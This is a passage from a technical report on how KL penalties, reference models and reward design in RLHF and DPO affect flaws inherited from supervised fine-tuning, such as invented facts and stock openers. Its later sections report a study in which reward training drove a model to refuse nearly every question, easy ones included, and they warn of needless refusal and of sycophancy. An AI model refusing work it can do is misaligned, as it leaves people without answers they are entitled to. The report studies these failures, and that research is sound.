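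Suppose a wrong year scores −1, an abstention scores 0, and the policy abstains in 0.1% of its responses. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one abstention is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. An abstention among 15 wrong years is strongly reinforced, with a normalized advantage of 3.9, compared with −0.26 for each wrong year. In the other 98.4% of groups, the policy can only learn which year to name. A lucky guess raises the probability of the right year for that person but doesn't help with other obscure poets.

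The table compares the sampling obstacle with the threshold that the penalty imposes, which follows from the formula for the log-odds at the optimum.

| Abstentions among the policy's responses | Groups of 16 with at least one | Expected abstentions in 10,000 groups | Reward advantage for even odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 1,600 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 160 | 0.69 |
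| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 16 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.16 | 1.38 |

The number of samples needed to find a response grows in proportion to its rarity, much faster than the threshold does. Between the first row and the last, the threshold triples while the number of samples rises ten-thousandfold. For very rare corrections, sampling is therefore likely to be a harder obstacle than the threshold at ordinary values of β. Lowering β doesn't make these corrections easier to sample at the start of training, when the policy is still the SFT model.

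A model that abstains 0.1% of the time can probably still learn to abstain more often. If it can't tell obscure people apart, it will apply what it learns about one of them to the others, so 160 well-rewarded abstentions could shift its behavior, and each shift makes the next abstention more likely. The OLMo 3 checkpoint that Becker and colleagues tested refused to write 9 of 500 biographies after SFT. If refusals were spread evenly, about a quarter of groups of 16 responses would contain one. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 would make abstentions rarer, cutting a 0.1% chance to about 0.02% if abstaining depends on one choice between two tokens.

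### The sampling trap and the learning trap

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, describe two ways a narrow reference model can obstruct training. In the sampling trap, the policy stays close to the reference and rarely produces the desired behavior. In the learning trap, the penalty or the DPO loss discourages the behavior even when it appears. They focus on distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output and tends to drop rare behavior. They therefore argue that developers should do preference training on the larger model before distilling it.

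A controlled experiment used points on a plane in place of text. The true distribution had eight clusters, and the reward was highest at the center of one of them. A broad model with six clusters stood for the large language model, and a distilled model with three or four stood for the small one. Over 20 random seeds and a range of values of β, training the broad model first and then distilling it gave higher reward and more points near the target than the reverse order. The three-cluster model began with fewer than half as many samples in the region of highest reward. Training widened this gap, and more iterations did not close it.

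The language-model experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small open models. Cha and Cho trained a model with 360 million parameters on samples from the 1.7-billion-parameter version, then distilled it into one with 135 million. The reward measured how probable a generated sentence was under a target model. Running PPO with a β of 0.7 before distillation, rather than after, gave a final model with higher reward, a closer match to the target and better coverage of the original distribution. Running DPO before distillation also improved reward and closeness to the target, but gave slightly worse coverage than running it after.

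Neither experiment isolates the effect of the penalty, because the two procedures differ simultaneously in the starting model, the reference and the size of the model trained with the reward. The target in the language experiment is also an odd stand-in for a rare behavior. Cha and Cho made it by distilling the 360-million-parameter model at a low temperature, which concentrates the target on text to which that model already assigns high probability.

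The results on the plane are some evidence that the starting point is to blame. Distilling first often failed even when β was 0.5 or below and rewards were as high as 10. If the nearest surviving cluster was one grid step from the target and as wide as the true clusters, the reference model's log density at the target was about 22 nats below its peak. A reward of 10 outweighs that gap once β is under about 0.44, so failures at smaller values would have to come from the starting point or from how training searched.

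Cha and Cho's account of the learning trap is too strong. They note that in PPO, the penalty on a desired response grows without limit as its probability under the reference approaches zero. That is true if the policy's own probability for the response stays fixed. But the policy starts out equal to the reference, so the penalty on even the rarest response is initially zero and grows only as the policy makes the response more common. *CARE-RFT* (2026) similarly overstates the penalty by describing it as forbidding exploration of tokens that are improbable under the reference, when a large enough reward can outweigh it.

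For DPO, Cha and Cho claim that the gradient vanishes when the reference gives the preferred response a tiny probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's log-odds has magnitude

β · σ(−β(Δ + c))

where Δ is the policy's log-odds for the preferred response. Cha and Cho evaluate this near Δ = 0, where the policy already finds the two responses equally likely. At the start of training Δ equals −c, so the gradient is β/2 for every pair, however badly the reference ranks it. It shrinks on the way to the reversal, and by how much depends on βc. For a 99-to-1 error it falls to 77% of its initial size at a β of 0.1, but to about 8% at the β of 0.7 that Cha and Cho used with SmolLM2. For a million-to-one error the figures are about 40% and 0.01%.

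The DPO version of the trap is a real problem when the penalty is strong or the lead is very large, but it is mild for most habits at a β of 0.1 or below. It could take effect from the first training step only if the reference differed from the starting model and ranked the pair much worse than that model did.

### Changing the reference and the starting model separately

Liu and colleagues kept the same SFT models as starting points but replaced the reference with a stronger model, either Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 or Llama 3 70B Instruct. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score over the values of β they tried.

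| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

With the starting weights fixed, changing the reference model changed the Mistral model's score by almost five points. The best result came at a β of 1.0, a hundred times the best value with the SFT model as reference, and nearly matched Mistral Instruct's own score of 20.6. A strong pull toward a good reference evidently helped. But the Tulu model got worse with the same reference, and each starting model did best with a reference from its own family. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reference has to resemble the model being trained.

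A more recent comparison of this kind produced a different result for reinforcement learning, where the effect of keeping the reference fixed depended on the algorithm. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B Base for 8,000 updates at a β of 0.01, either keeping the reference fixed or replacing it with the current policy every 160 updates. Under GRPO, average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with the fixed reference (42.6%) as with the moving one (42.4%). Two other algorithms did better with the moving reference. AGRO rose from 41.5% to 45.1%, and the paper's own method rose from 33.0% to 46.6%. Some of these figures come from a single seed, but the difference between algorithms is large.

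A training method can sample from the current policy while keeping its reference fixed. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points to an online version of IPO, a relative of DPO, that draws new responses from the current policy but keeps the original reference in its loss. The policy can therefore sample a correction and still be penalized for its distance from the SFT model. The training of Kimi K2, by contrast, uses the current policy as its reference.

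Runs without a KL penalty show the effect of the starting model alone. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) traces the trend toward dropping the penalty to DAPO, a 2025 recipe, but notes that the KL term helped exploration in ProRL, another 2025 method. Damage from SFT does not necessarily persist in runs without the penalty. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can restore abilities on unfamiliar tasks that SFT had impaired, and the PPO objective it gives contains no KL term.

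Dropping the penalty can also harm qualities that a developer hoped to improve. *CARE-RFT* compared reward training with and without the penalty. The unpenalized model gained more on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it lost calibration and factual accuracy that the penalized model kept. A reference model that is overconfident on some questions may still be better calibrated than a policy trained without the penalty.

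Adnan, Srun and Kuhn (2026) make the clearest claim that the KL penalty preserved an SFT model's bias, in *From Evaluation to Optimisation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to name the type of security flaw in a piece of Python code and scored it with an error penalty that is smaller for near misses. The untrained model's total penalty on 342 test functions was 753. The total was 691 after GRPO from that model, but 1,451 after GRPO from an SFT checkpoint. Adnan and colleagues conclude that the SFT model favored CWE-89 (SQL injection) and that the KL term prevented GRPO from correcting this bias.

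Their experiment can't support that conclusion. The starting model and the reference changed together, and they ran the SFT version only at a β of 0.04, with one run for each dataset. Both runs in question went through 121 training prompts twice, sampling eight responses per prompt each time, for a total of fewer than 2,000 responses. Training that short might leave a bias in place even without a KL penalty. The diagnosis also fits their data poorly. CWE-89 was the right answer for 54% of the test functions, so a bias toward it should have helped on those.

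Adnan and colleagues varied β for runs that started from the untrained model. Halving it from 0.04 to 0.02 reduced the error total by 4% to 5%, while doubling the group size from 8 to 16 reduced it by about 7%. Both effects are small compared with the twofold difference between the starting models, though β might have mattered more with a biased reference model.

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used SFT to make Llama 3.1 8B more or less prone to repeating itself, and more or less sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. They applied DPO either to the original model or to the SFT model. For each flaw, they found a small set of internal directions whose activity correlated with it, and measured how far training moved those directions on a scale from 1 (no movement) to 0 (nothing in common with the old directions).

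The overlap with the original model averaged 0.94 after DPO alone and 0.75 after SFT alone. After SFT followed by DPO it was between 0.60 and 0.72, so DPO had not undone the changes that SFT made. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the internal basis of a behavior and that reward training mostly changes how much the model uses that basis. These results are consistent with a model keeping a flaw it inherited from SFT, but they don't show whether DPO could correct one, because the DPO stage always pushed in the same direction as the SFT stage before it. Wang and colleagues also didn't vary the reference model independently of the starting weights.

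### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these experiments tracks a single flaw learned during SFT through reward training at several values of β. GX-Chen and colleagues came close with their two-answer example, where the policy changed its preference near the predicted β, but that flaw was only a number in a toy distribution.

A suitable test would start with two SFT models trained on the same questions about people. One would be trained to always answer with a year, and the other to answer "I don't know" to the questions it can't answer, as in the relabeling experiment of Kang and colleagues. A program would compute the reward, to avoid the errors of a reward model. For questions about invented people, an abstention could score 0 and any year −0.5. The runs would cover all four combinations of starting model and reference model, each at several values of β, including zero.

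If the flawed reference abstains 1% of the time and the penalty determines the outcome, the formula for the optimum gives these rates of abstention whichever model training starts from:

| β | Log-odds of abstaining | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | +0.4 | 60% |
| 0.05 | +5.4 | 99.6% |

A plot of the log-odds against 1/β would be a straight line with a slope of 0.5, the reward advantage. If the starting point determines the outcome instead, runs that start from the flawed model would keep naming years at every β, including β = 0, and changing the reference model would make little difference.

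The most informative test would pair a clean starting model with a flawed reference. With β at 0.2 and a long enough run, the model should learn to name years for invented people, even though it began by abstaining and the reward favors abstention. Neither the starting weights nor sampling would explain this result.

A further set of runs could place one written abstention in every group of 16, correcting for the fact that the policy did not generate it. If the flaw then disappeared where it had previously survived, the policy's failure to sample abstentions would be the cause of its earlier survival. The researchers would need to run several seeds and measure the flaw by sampling at a temperature of 1 throughout training, because a test that always takes the most probable token could show no change while the rate of abstention rose from 1% to 40%.

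## When the reward shares the flaw or overcorrects it

In the experiment just proposed, a program computes the reward, so the reward certainly opposes the flaw. In ordinary RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained on people's choices, and it may favor the flaw. If it does, the good response's reward advantage is negative, so reward training makes the flaw more common than it was in the SFT model, and raising β limits the increase. A KL penalty therefore protects a flaw only when the reward opposes it.

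### InstructGPT made up more than its SFT model

One of Goldberg's readers cited InstructGPT's hallucination figures as evidence against his argument. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a web page that accompanied the InstructGPT paper in January 2022, reports the figures for all model sizes combined.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with made-up information, closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
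| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

By the first measure, the reward-trained model made things up more than twice as often as the SFT model. The paper reports an even higher rate for InstructGPT, 21%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if SFT taught models to invent facts and reward training corrected the problem.

They cover only closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text, where the response should contain only information from the input. Goldberg had excluded such tasks because the model doesn't need its own knowledge to do them. These tasks (summarization, closed question answering and extraction) also made up less than 9% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for their reward model.

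TruthfulQA is closer to Goldberg's subject. It asks questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and the model must answer from what it knows. Ouyang and colleagues report how often automatic graders judged the answers true, and how often they judged them both true and informative. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of answers that were true but uninformative. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models with a plain question-and-answer prompt. The last column shows the version they call InstructGPT, whose training also mixed in pretraining text.

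| Answers | SFT model | Reward training only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| True but uninformative | 24.4% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False | 48.5% | 24.5% | 28.8% |

On TruthfulQA, reward training roughly halved the false answers and nearly eliminated the noncommittal ones, which had made up a quarter of the SFT model's output. The gain in accuracy depended on model size, and the smallest InstructGPT model was barely better than its SFT counterpart. However, TruthfulQA tests well-known misconceptions, so these results are only weak evidence of how the policy answers questions about obscure poets.

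The labeling instructions may explain the higher rate on closed-domain tasks. Labelers were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from people who would accept some invention in a more helpful answer, while inventions were counted under different instructions.

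Length may also contribute. Labelers marked each response as containing a hallucination or not, so a longer response has more chances to contain one. If every passage of a given length carried the same risk, writing 2.3 times as much would alone raise the share of responses with a hallucination from 7.8% to 17.2%.

The comparison also involves two different SFT models. The baseline was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs. Reinforcement learning started from a model trained on them for 2 epochs, with some pretraining text mixed in, and that model was also the reference for the KL penalty. Nobody published its hallucination rate. If it was near the baseline's 7.8%, the penalty was reducing InstructGPT's hallucinations, and a β above the 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used would have reduced them further.

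The figures are evidence against the general claim that SFT causes hallucination and reward training removes it. But the SFT model may not have had this flaw on these tasks, so the figures are not evidence that the KL penalty is harmless.

### How a guess comes to earn more than an admission

Raters often can't check whether an answer is correct. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, crowd workers rated most of an imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, although the model was far less accurate. Judges are also known to prefer long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 adjusts its scores for length.

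A small calculation shows how much checking a reward needs. Suppose a rater gives +1 to a year that looks right, −1 to a year that the rater discovers to be wrong, and 0 to an abstention. The model's guess about the poet is right 10% of the time, and raters catch a share d of the wrong years. Naming a year then scores on average

0.1 + 0.9 · (1 − 2d)

which is positive whenever d is below about 56%. Every rater dislikes errors as much as they like correct answers, and yet the reward favors guessing unless they catch more than half of the errors.

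With a β of 0.1 and an SFT model that names a year 99% of the time, abstention needs a reward advantage of 0.46 to become as likely as guessing. Raters would have to catch 81% of the errors to produce that advantage. If they catch between 56% and 81%, the reward favors abstention but the KL penalty keeps guessing more likely, so a lower β helps. If they catch fewer than 56%, the reward itself favors guessing, and a lower β makes the problem worse. A developer who sees only that the model invents birth years can't tell which case applies.

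Automatic grading catches the errors but often doesn't penalize them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes up an argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025). When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues want tests to subtract points for errors, give abstention zero or partial credit, and tell the model how many points are at stake. The same argument applies to training with verifiable rewards. Che and colleagues cite *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025), which reported that standard reinforcement learning made a model refuse less often.

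Kang and colleagues showed that a model's tendency to guess depends on the reward for abstaining. They trained two versions of Llama 2 7B with PPO on multiple-choice and short factual questions, giving +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first version also received −3 for abstaining, while the second received 0. As the questions became less familiar, the first guessed more and the second abstained more.

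The first reward never makes abstaining worthwhile, while the second should make a model abstain when its chance of being right is below 60%. Both versions used the same questions and algorithm, so the difference comes from the score for abstaining.

### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

Checking every claim in a long response is too slow during training, so developers train a reward model to do it. That model also has gaps in its knowledge. For example, it has to score the claim that a minor poet was born in 1874 without any information about her birth year.

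Kang and colleagues expected a reward model to fall back on a blind guess, as their supervised models had. To test this, they trained two reward models to label answers as correct or incorrect. In both training sets, half the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in the first set and all incorrect in the second. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model predicted that almost any answer was correct, and the second that almost any answer was incorrect.

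A reward model that underrates unfamiliar claims teaches the policy to leave them out, which loses some information, while one that overrates them rewards the policy for inventing claims. The overrating can come from the same mismatch of knowledge that spoils demonstrations. When a reward model learns from a stronger model's responses, many of the claims about obscure subjects are true, but the reward model can't verify them. It learns that unfamiliar claims tend to be true, and then scores a weaker policy's inventions as though they were the stronger model's claims.

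The remedy that Kang and colleagues tested is to collect the reward model's training responses from a model with the same gaps.

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model to write biographies or plot summaries.
2. Sample responses from it.
3. Score them with an automatic fact checker, at +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one.
4. Train a reward model, starting from the same pretrained model, to predict the scores.

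Where the reward model lacks knowledge, the model that wrote its training responses lacked it too and mostly made things up, so unfamiliar claims in the training data tend to have low scores. Kang and colleagues call a reward model trained this way conservative. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's responses to the same prompts, scored in the same way. Unlike the conservative model, the standard one greatly overestimated the rewards of responses about unfamiliar subjects.

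They then ran PPO from the same SFT model with each. The table gives the average share of facts that were true.

| Task | SFT model | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two reward-trained models stated about the same number of true facts, so the gain came from dropping false ones. In plot descriptions, the ratio of false to true facts fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.25. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described a series of short films featuring puppets. That is still not quite right, since the show was a television series, but the description makes far fewer specific claims.

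Kang and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that a faulty reward can preserve an inherited flaw. They changed only the reward model between PPO runs, keeping the starting weights and any penalty the same. If they had looked only at the run with the standard reward model, they might have blamed the KL penalty for a plot summarizer that still got nearly half of its facts wrong. The experiment doesn't rule out that the penalty also had an effect, because they did not vary it. They also tested only one small model, trained separately for each task.

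### A bonus for typical text

Rewards can share flaws of style in a similar way. People tend to like text that reads as familiar, and language models usually give such text a high probability. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) calls this tendency typicality bias.

Suppose that raters score a response by its real quality q(y) plus a bonus of t · ln reference(y | x), where t is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum turns the bonus into extra powers of the reference:

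optimum(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x)^(1 + t/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

For two equally good responses, the optimal policy's odds are the SFT model's odds raised to the power 1 + t/β. If t equals β, the odds are squared, so a 3-to-1 preference in the SFT model becomes 9 to 1. An opener that the SFT model uses 98% of the time has odds of 49 to 1, which become 2,401 to 1.

Even a slight bias toward more probable responses is enough to matter. With t at 0.1, raters choosing between two equally good responses prefer one that is ten times as probable 56% of the time. The table shows how such a bias affects a 3-to-1 habit. The last two columns show how much better in real quality the rarer response must be to become as likely as the common one.

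| β | Odds after training | Advantage needed with the bias | Advantage needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 729 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With this bias, a weaker penalty makes the habit more common, whereas without it the odds between equally good responses would stay at 3 to 1 for every β. Lowering β still reduces the advantage a better response needs, but never below t · ln 3, or 0.11 here. In the terms of Slocum and colleagues, the bias adds t to the coefficient on the cross-entropy between policy and reference but does not change the coefficient that preserves variety. Raters with this bias therefore pull the policy further toward the SFT model, and the developer cannot remove this additional pull by changing β.

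The formula fits choices between responses of similar length. Longer responses have lower total probabilities, so a bonus on ln reference(y | x) would imply that raters prefer short answers, but they often prefer long ones. A realistic account would need a separate term for length.

Raters can also favor a habit for reasons unrelated to its probability. In the data that Peng and colleagues examined, raters favored responses with "not X, but Y". Training on those choices, whatever the reason for them, would reinforce the construction with or without a KL penalty.

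### Rewards that penalize errors and spare abstention

A reward meant to correct a flaw can also overcorrect it. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, from which the reward model may have learned to reward hedging in general.

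A program can apply a more exact rule by giving +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. A model that has a probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering. This is positive when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), a threshold known as Chow's rule. At λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. At λ = 4.5, it should be at least 82% sure.

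Several groups have trained models with rewards of this kind. Wei, Yang and colleagues used three reward levels with GRPO in *TruthRL* (2025). Che and colleagues count it as a success because it reduced hallucination without runaway refusal. Gao, Huang and colleagues tie the reward to the boundary of what the model knows in *KARL* (2026), and they describe an "abstention trap" as an obstacle. Che and colleagues tried to explain such failures and found a severe one.

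### A model that stopped answering

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on short factual questions, of which 80% were hard and 20% easy. The model got the hard ones right between 15% and 35% of the time and the easy ones at least 90% of the time. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, one meaning that an answer would follow and the other ending the response as a refusal. This let them read the exact probability of answering each question without sampling. The reward used λ = 4.5, and the objective included a KL penalty toward the original model.

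The right policy is to answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. In all three runs, which used different random seeds, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions held out of training fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer correctly. When Che and colleagues forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training.

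The hard questions caused the collapse. At 25% accuracy, answering a hard question earns an average reward of −3.1, while at 95% accuracy, answering an easy one earns +0.7. Weighted by the number of questions of each kind, the hard questions push against answering about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push for it. The quickest way to raise the average reward is to make the model refuse all questions more often, including the easy ones. In a control experiment, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL penalty, and the median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000.

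Someone watching the reward would have seen it improve, because with the accuracies above, a model that answers everything averages a reward of about −2.4 and one that refuses everything averages 0. A perfectly selective model would average only about +0.15.

### Why the KL penalty did not hold the model back

The original model almost always answered, so a penalty for moving away from it should have resisted the collapse into refusing everything. One reason it failed is that the penalty for refusing everything is limited. If the original model answers 99% of the time, removing all its answers produces a KL divergence of −ln(1 − 0.99), or 4.6 nats. This change raises the reward by about 2.3, so the penalty could outweigh the gain only at a β above 0.5, far higher than developers normally use.

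This comparison doesn't make refusing everything the best policy, because a selective model would earn more. What traps the model is a feature of the gradients. Let v be the log-odds of answering a question, v₀ their value in the original model and p the current probability of answering. If m is the average reward for answering, a training step changes v in proportion to

p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

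The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), so both effects shrink toward zero as p does. The table shows their size for an easy question that the original model answered 99% of the time, with m at 0.725 and β at 0.02. The last column is explained below.

| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty | Pull from the opposite KL |
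|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.0072 | 0.0018 | 0.020 |
| 0.01% | 0.00007 | 0.00003 | 0.020 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0000007 | 0.0000004 | 0.020 |

The reward and the KL penalty both still push the model toward answering, but at an answer rate of 0.01% the reward's push is about 2,500 times weaker than at 50%, and the penalty's is about 800 times weaker. Che and colleagues measured the gradients on the choice to answer at the end of the collapsed runs. The gradient from the reward was exactly zero, and the gradient from the penalty was less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control at the same step, the reward gradient was 108.

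If a model never answers, reward training has no correct answers to reinforce, which is the sampling obstacle in reverse. The KL penalty is estimated from the policy's own responses, so it can't restore a kind of response that the policy no longer produces.

The direction of the divergence matters. The last column of the table uses KL(reference || policy), which averages over the reference's responses. This penalty grows without limit as the policy drops something the reference often wrote, and its pull on the policy toward the reference does not fade. With a β of 0.02 and an average loss of 2.4 for each answer, it would stop the decline at an answer rate of about 0.8%. That is very low, but about one in eight groups of 16 responses would still contain an answer to learn from. Che and colleagues call this direction the "reverse KL", but most of the literature, like this report, uses that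 name for the RLHF penalty that failed, KL(policy || reference).

If the model could adjust v separately for each question, the collapse would not be permanent. The log-odds would settle at the optimum, v₀ + m/β, and the model would keep answering the easy questions. The collapse requires that questions share the parameters that determine whether the model answers, that refusing is a distinct action, and that answering everything loses reward on average.

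### How the training algorithm changes the penalty for errors

Their main runs compared each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and Che and colleagues show that this can remove the effect of the chosen λ. Suppose one response in a group of 16 answers and the other 15 abstain. If the answer is wrong, it scores −4.5 and the others score 0. After normalization, its advantage is −3.9 whatever the λ. A correct answer would have an advantage of +3.9.

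When answers are this rare, the update therefore penalizes an error exactly as much as it rewards a correct answer. The confidence threshold for answering drops from 82% to 50%, so training encourages the model to answer when it is, say, 60% sure, which the reward was meant to discourage. When answers are common, the intended penalty still applies. On questions where its confidence falls between the two thresholds, the model ends up answering about once per group, so the group size determines how often it abstains.

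Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by exact calculation and by training a small component to choose between answering and refusing, using features from Qwen2.5. At λ = 1, the value *TruthRL* used, normalization changes nothing because the penalty for an error already equals the reward for a correct answer.

### Late recovery and the limits of the result

The larger Qwen2.5 7B started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could answer when offered the option to abstain. Its answer rate still collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the model began to answer again, and the median for easy questions returned to 1.0. The average reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could have answered. If training had stopped at step 5,000, the collapse would have looked permanent. The recovery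 occurred in a single run, and the 1.5B models showed none by step 8,000.

Che and colleagues chose a training mix in which answering every question loses reward, and the collapse does not occur without that condition. The condition may not be rare in practice. When AA-Omniscience, a 2025 knowledge test that scores models with λ = 1, first appeared, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. But a developer can avoid this condition by choosing easier questions or supplying documents that contain the answers, and Che and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the collapse did not occur in *TruthRL*.

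Both models also belong to one family and answered short factual questions. They chose between two symbols at the first token, which made refusal a single, clearly marked action. An assistant that refuses in its own words can begin in many ways, or give part of an answer before admitting doubt, and nobody has tested whether it would collapse as quickly. Grading errors matter less. A manual check of 3,600 answers showed that the program had marked some correct ones as wrong, but correcting these errors would still leave average accuracy on the training mix at about 46%, well below the 82% threshold.

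### Reporting confidence and abstaining later

The repair that Che and colleagues propose removes refusal from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when c equals the true probability of being right. After training, a developer sets a threshold and shows "I don't know" in place of any answer whose confidence falls below it. The model keeps answering every question during training, so every question still provides a signal.

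The weight α on correctness has to be greater than 1. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 receives an average reward of 0.79, but it would receive 1 if it got every question wrong and reported 0. At α = 2, the value Che and colleagues used, the first policy receives 1.39 and the second still receives 1, so the model gains by being right.

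In three runs with the 1.5B model, the share of questions it would answer at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% on questions that it answers correctly more than 90% of the time. Its confidence on these questions was far too low at the start and remained too low on some. The model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of its confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% of questions answered, 94% accuracy and a squared error of 0.05.

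In these experiments, a small linear component computed the confidence from the model's internal state, and the model did not put it into words. A chatbot would need either such a component in the deployed system or training to state its confidence, which Che and colleagues did not test. They cite evidence that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. In the poet example, a model could then report high confidence in 1874 mainly because it had just written that year.

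## Ways to correct inherited flaws, and what they cost

The confidence score that Che and colleagues propose keeps a bad guess about the poet from reaching the user, but the model still generates such guesses. A developer can change the model's behavior by altering the demonstrations, the reference policy, the size of β or the form of the penalty.

### Adding abstentions to the demonstrations

The SFT model usually serves as the reference, so correcting a flaw during SFT avoids the KL penalty for correcting it later. As in Kang and colleagues' relabeling experiment, a developer can find the factual questions that the pretrained model mostly gets wrong, but replace only some of their answers with "I don't know".

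Suppose that without the new demonstrations, the SFT model would abstain on 0.1% of questions like the one about the poet. The odds against abstaining are then 999 to 1, so by the log-odds identity, abstaining must have a reward β · ln 999, or 6.9β, higher than naming a year to become equally likely. If the new demonstrations raise the abstention rate to 5%, the odds fall to 19 to 1 and the required reward advantage falls to 2.9β. The third column of the table assumes a β of 0.1 and a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

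| SFT model abstains | Advantage for even odds | Optimum mostly abstains if its chance of being right is below | Groups of 16 with an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9β | 15% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 4.6β | 27% | 15% |
| 5% | 2.9β | 35% | 56% |
| 10% | 2.2β | 39% | 81% |

The change helps with sampling even more than with the threshold. If an algorithm samples 16 responses to each question, more than half of the groups would contain at least one abstention, instead of about one in 60.

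The relevant abstention rate is the one on questions the model can't answer. If 400 demonstrations are about people the model doesn't know, a model that imitated them perfectly would need only 20 abstentions among them to reach a rate of 5%. A real model may fall short, because the other 380 still train it to assert things it doesn't know. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, material like those 380 demonstrations almost cancelled the effect of 302 refusals. A developer should therefore measure the abstention rate after SFT.

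Replacing every unfamiliar answer in the fine-tuning data with an abstention prevents more wrong answers but also loses more right ones. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, their model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and 7 fewer right ones. Replacing only some of the unfamiliar answers would let the model learn during reward training when abstaining earns a higher reward. That combination appears to be untested.

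The main risk is needless refusal. Suppose the SFT model generalizes too broadly and abstains on 5% of all questions, including the one about Darwin. A reward based on whether answers are correct will fix this. If the model is right 95% of the time, the average reward for answering is 0.9, and at a β of 0.1 the optimal policy abstains about six times in a million. But if a reward model scores a polite refusal as highly as a right answer, the policy will still abstain on 5% of questions at any β.

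The new demonstrations also lower the KL penalty for a policy that always abstains. Its divergence is 6.9 nats from an SFT model that abstains 0.1% of the time, but only 3.0 nats from one that abstains 5% of the time. The penalty would then do less to prevent the collapse that Che and colleagues observed.

### Using a different reference

A developer can also start from the SFT model but compute the penalty against a different model, such as the base model, which was not trained on the demonstrations. When a habit doesn't affect the reward, the optimal policy shows it as often as the reference model does. With the base model as the reference, the penalty would therefore reduce the share of answers that open with "Great question!" from the SFT model's 98% to the base model's 0.1%.

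Penalizing divergence from the base model also works against useful conventions. Suppose the base model stops after answering a question only 5% of the time and otherwise writes another question. Getting the policy to stop 99% of the time would add at least 2.9 nats of divergence, and at a β of 0.1, the reward for stopping would have to be 0.75 higher than the reward for continuing. The base model is probably little help with abstention, because people who answer questions on web pages seldom say that they don't know.

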